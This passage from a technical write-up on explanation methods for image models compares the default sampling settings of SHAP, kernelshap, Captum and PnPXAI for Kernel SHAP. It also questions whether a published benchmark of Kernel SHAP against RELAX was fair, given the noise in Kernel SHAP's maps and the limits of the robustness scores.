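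Comparing batches of masks is another way to estimate RELAX's standard error without separate repeats. The code already processes its 3,000 masks in batches to save memory. If it stored the normalised map from each of ten batches of 300, the standard deviation of the ten maps divided by $\sqrt{10}$ would estimate the standard error of the combined map. That estimate would be uncertain by about 24 percent, which is good enough for a forecast.

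### Default settings

Many users never choose the number of draws, and the defaults differ by a factor of more than 100.

| Software | Default number of draws | Parts that receive a score | Fill for hidden parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 3,000 | pixels, through a 7 × 7 grid | zero |
| SHAP library | 2d + 2,048 | each input feature | background data from the user |
| *kernelshap* (R) | all coalitions for up to 8 features, iterative sampling for more | each input feature | 200 background rows |
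| Captum | 25 | each number in the input | zero |
| PnPXAI | 25 | image segments | zero |

The documentation of SHAP, the standard Python library for Kernel SHAP, gives the formula 2d + 2,048 for the number of samples, where d is the number of features. With up to 11 features, this is enough to evaluate every coalition. The documentation also recommends replacing a large background dataset with a single reference input or a summary of the data.

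The feature selection setting is less visible but matters more for image maps. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library has by default selected ten features and given all others a score of zero. A map of 49 cells therefore has at least 39 blank cells, however many affect the model's output. Cells ranked near tenth can switch between zero and a substantial score from run to run. Earlier versions selected features by a statistical criterion if they had evaluated less than 20 percent of the possible coalitions, and otherwise kept all features. Updating the library can therefore change the map, even with the same program and random seed.

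The R package *kernelshap* avoids sampling where possible. With its default of 200 background rows, an exact explanation of eight features takes up to 256 × 200 = 51,200 predictions.

The source code of Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, sets the default for Kernel SHAP to 25 samples, although the documentation page, *KernelShap*, gives 25 in one place and 50 in another. The first two samples are the intact input and the fully hidden input, so only 23 are random coalitions. The example in the documentation uses 200 samples to explain an input with only 16 features.

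Unless the user groups the pixels, Captum treats every number in the input as a separate feature. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the regression then has 25 equations for 150,528 coefficients, and infinitely many solutions fit them perfectly. Captum returns one that depends almost entirely on the random coalitions. Even if the pixels are grouped into a 7 × 7 grid, 23 random coalitions cannot determine the 48 free coefficients.

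Taking more draws is not a practical way to get stable scores for single pixels. With 50,176 pixels, the regression needs at least 50,175 independent coalitions to have a unique solution, and its matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes. Unbiased Kernel SHAP avoids the regression, but its scores are still too noisy. If the similarity has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the program subtracts the mean similarity, a pixel's score after 3,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.009, while the average Shapley value is at most 0.00002.

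Captum's documentation accordingly recommends grouping pixels into a small number of regions. *KernelShap* in PnPXAI, a toolkit that combines several explanation methods, groups them automatically with an image segmentation algorithm, but also uses only 25 samples by default. However, grouping gives every pixel in a region the same score, and different regions define a different game with different Shapley values. Segmenting an image again after a slight change can alter the regions, which would make the explanation less robust even if the scores were exact.

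### Kernel SHAP and RELAX on the same photographs

In REPEAT, Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the quality of maps from Kernel SHAP and RELAX. Higher localisation scores and lower robustness scores are better.

| Photographs and network | Localisation, Kernel SHAP | Localisation, RELAX | Robustness, Kernel SHAP | Robustness, RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.51 | 0.01 |
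| COCO, vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| PASCAL VOC, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 0.01 |

RELAX looks far better than Kernel SHAP, but the description of the set-up gives neither the number of draws used for Kernel SHAP nor the regions it scored. If Kernel SHAP was run with Captum's defaults, its maps would have been almost pure noise, and the comparison would reflect the settings rather than the method.

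The robustness scores fit that explanation. Suppose the score is the length of the change in a map divided by the length of the original map. Two unrelated maps of equal length whose values fluctuate around zero would then score about $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. Kernel SHAP's scores of 1.50 to 1.58 are slightly worse, which could happen if the score is the largest change over several altered inputs.

On the same assumption, RELAX's score of 0.01 is almost meaningless because its maps consist mostly of a constant of about 0.8. If the pattern added to this constant has a standard deviation of 0.005, two maps with completely unrelated patterns would score 0.009, which rounds to 0.01. The robustness score therefore could not have detected a complete change in RELAX's patterns, although the steady pointing-game results show that they do not change completely.

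Noise alone does not explain all of Kernel SHAP's results. A map of pure noise does not depend on the network, so its expected localisation score should be the same for both networks. That holds for COCO, but on PASCAL VOC the scores were 0.29 and 0.44. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, at least one set of maps must have contained some information about the photographs.

The two methods also explained different value functions, an inner product of representations for Kernel SHAP and a cosine similarity for RELAX. A fair test would use the same 49 cells, similarity score and number of model runs for both methods, and would subtract the constant from RELAX's maps before measuring how much they change. Running each method twice on the unaltered photographs would show how much of the measured change comes from the masks.
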